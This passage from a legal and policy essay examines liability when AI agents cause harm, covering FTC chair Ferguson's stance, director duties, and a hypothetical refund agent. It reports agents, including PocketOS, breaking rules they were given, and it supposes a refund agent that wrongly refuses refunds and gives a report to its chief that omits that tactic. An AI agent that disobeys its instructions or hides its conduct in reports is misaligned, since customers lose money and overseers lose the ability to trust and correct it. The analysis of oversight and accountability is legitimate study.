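Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), takes a similar view of "rogue" agents. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he promised at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He argued that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that when AI companies had described a system as out of control, audit trails later showed that it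 had done what it was told.

Ferguson is right about who should be held responsible but too confident about the facts, because the PocketOS agent broke rules it had been given, as did many agents in the benchmarks. Brinsa argues more convincingly that the PocketOS agent never exceeded the access people had left open to it. A company can be responsible for leaving that access open even when the agent disobeys.

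Ferguson wants to use existing law before Congress writes more. In April he told lawmakers that the FTC shouldn't be an overarching regulator of AI (Koenig, 2026, *Chair Says FTC Shouldn't Be 'All-Purpose AI Regulator'*). The agency has since acted on his September speech, though the speech was not a rule or a ruling. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, the FTC has opened an investigation that covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, and plans to seek testimony from executives.

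The FTC's existing power suits the refund case fairly well. The agency can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the injury. Getting consumers' money back is harder. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to do this, and the slower way may require proof that a reasonable person would have known the practice was dishonest.

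Zweifel-Keegan expects Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails to become an informal national standard, under which companies need permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and which limits applied. For the refund agent, such a log would show that the chief approved a 15% cut and that nobody limited requests for documents. The log would be useful evidence against the retailer, so the retailer has a reason to set that limit beforehand.

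### The four refund cases under three standards

Assume that the agent's tactic broke consumer law, that the retailer suffered some loss as a result, and that the operations chief is an officer. The table shows who would probably be liable:

| What reached a person | Bad faith | Reasonable care | Company liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Only the total cost of refunds | Nobody | The chief, for setting the target without arranging to hear about refusals | The retailer |
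| 2. The agent's own report, which omitted the tactic | Nobody | The chief, for accepting the report unchecked. The directors could rely on the chief. | The retailer |
| 3. A report that complaints had doubled | Nobody, unless the chief already suspected the cause | The chief, and any director who saw the report and ignored it | The retailer |
| 4. A clear warning to the chief | The chief, if the chief knowingly let the violation continue | The chief | The retailer |

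The last column never changes because customers lose the same amount in every version. What people at the retailer knew might affect the size of a fine, but it shouldn't affect whether a customer with a valid claim gets $20.

Changing the standard from bad faith to reasonable care matters most in the first three versions, where the chief goes from probably safe to probably liable. It makes much less difference to the directors, who left refunds to a senior officer they had no reason to doubt. That would probably satisfy section 190 as well. At Star, too, the executives paid but the non-executive directors did not.

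Reasonable care would therefore mainly shift responsibility to the person who gave the agent its goal, who is usually best placed to limit it. But it would not repay the customers, because any damages the chief paid for breaching a duty to the retailer would go to the retailer, even if the retailer had kept the customers' money.

### What stricter rules could cost

Critics usually object that liability for carelessness makes directors too cautious. A director who receives a fixed fee gains little if a bold decision succeeds and could lose a house if it fails. After *Van Gorkom* raised this fear, Delaware's legislature let companies protect directors from such claims. Australian directors do face liability for carelessness, and companies there still find people to serve, which is some reassurance. But the Star judgment doesn't prove that the balance is right, because nobody can count the good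 decisions that directors were too cautious to make.

Strict rules that apply only to AI agents could also keep worse human systems in place. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 3% of valid claims and an agent wrongly refuses 2%. A chief who was personally liable only for the agent's mistakes would be safer keeping the clerks, although more customers would lose money. A rule that makes the retailer pay for every wrongful refusal, whether a clerk or the agent made it, avoids this problem.

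Company liability may instead deter too little. The agent's tactic saves the retailer $24,000 a day in refunds to 1,200 customers. If only one in 50 of them demanded the money and got it, the retailer would repay $480 and keep $23,520. Moffatt pursued Air Canada for about 15 months, and few people would do that for $20. Customers would need a class action or a regulator for the liability to deter the retailer.

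Stricter duties also don't necessarily produce better oversight. In 2019, Australia's company regulator reviewed seven very large financial institutions, whose directors already owed a duty of reasonable care. According to Hodge and Tame, the review found that important information about non-financial risks was often buried in long board papers, and that some minutes contained little evidence that directors had engaged with it.

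Rules on human oversight are easy to satisfy on paper. A company can appoint a trained person with formal authority and give that person 436 alerts a day to review. Regulators could ask for evidence that oversight works, such as the share of planted violations that reviewers caught. That figure is much harder to produce through paperwork alone, and regulators could check it by planting violations themselves.

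The person reading the alerts is also easy to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*, because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, who police said had been watching a show on her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

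The person at the wheel could have braked, but Uber had prevented the car's computer from braking in an emergency and relied on her alone to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. It is hard to see why only she should have faced a criminal court.

Under *Park*, an officer who had no power to prevent a violation is not guilty. That limit is sensible, and any stricter standard for AI agents should include it. Courts should look at the power a person had in practice. A refund supervisor who can read alerts but can't change the agent's instructions, slow it down or switch it off has almost no power to prevent violations. If the law punished that supervisor for missing an alert, the retailer could protect its senior staff cheaply by hiring someone to watch alerts.
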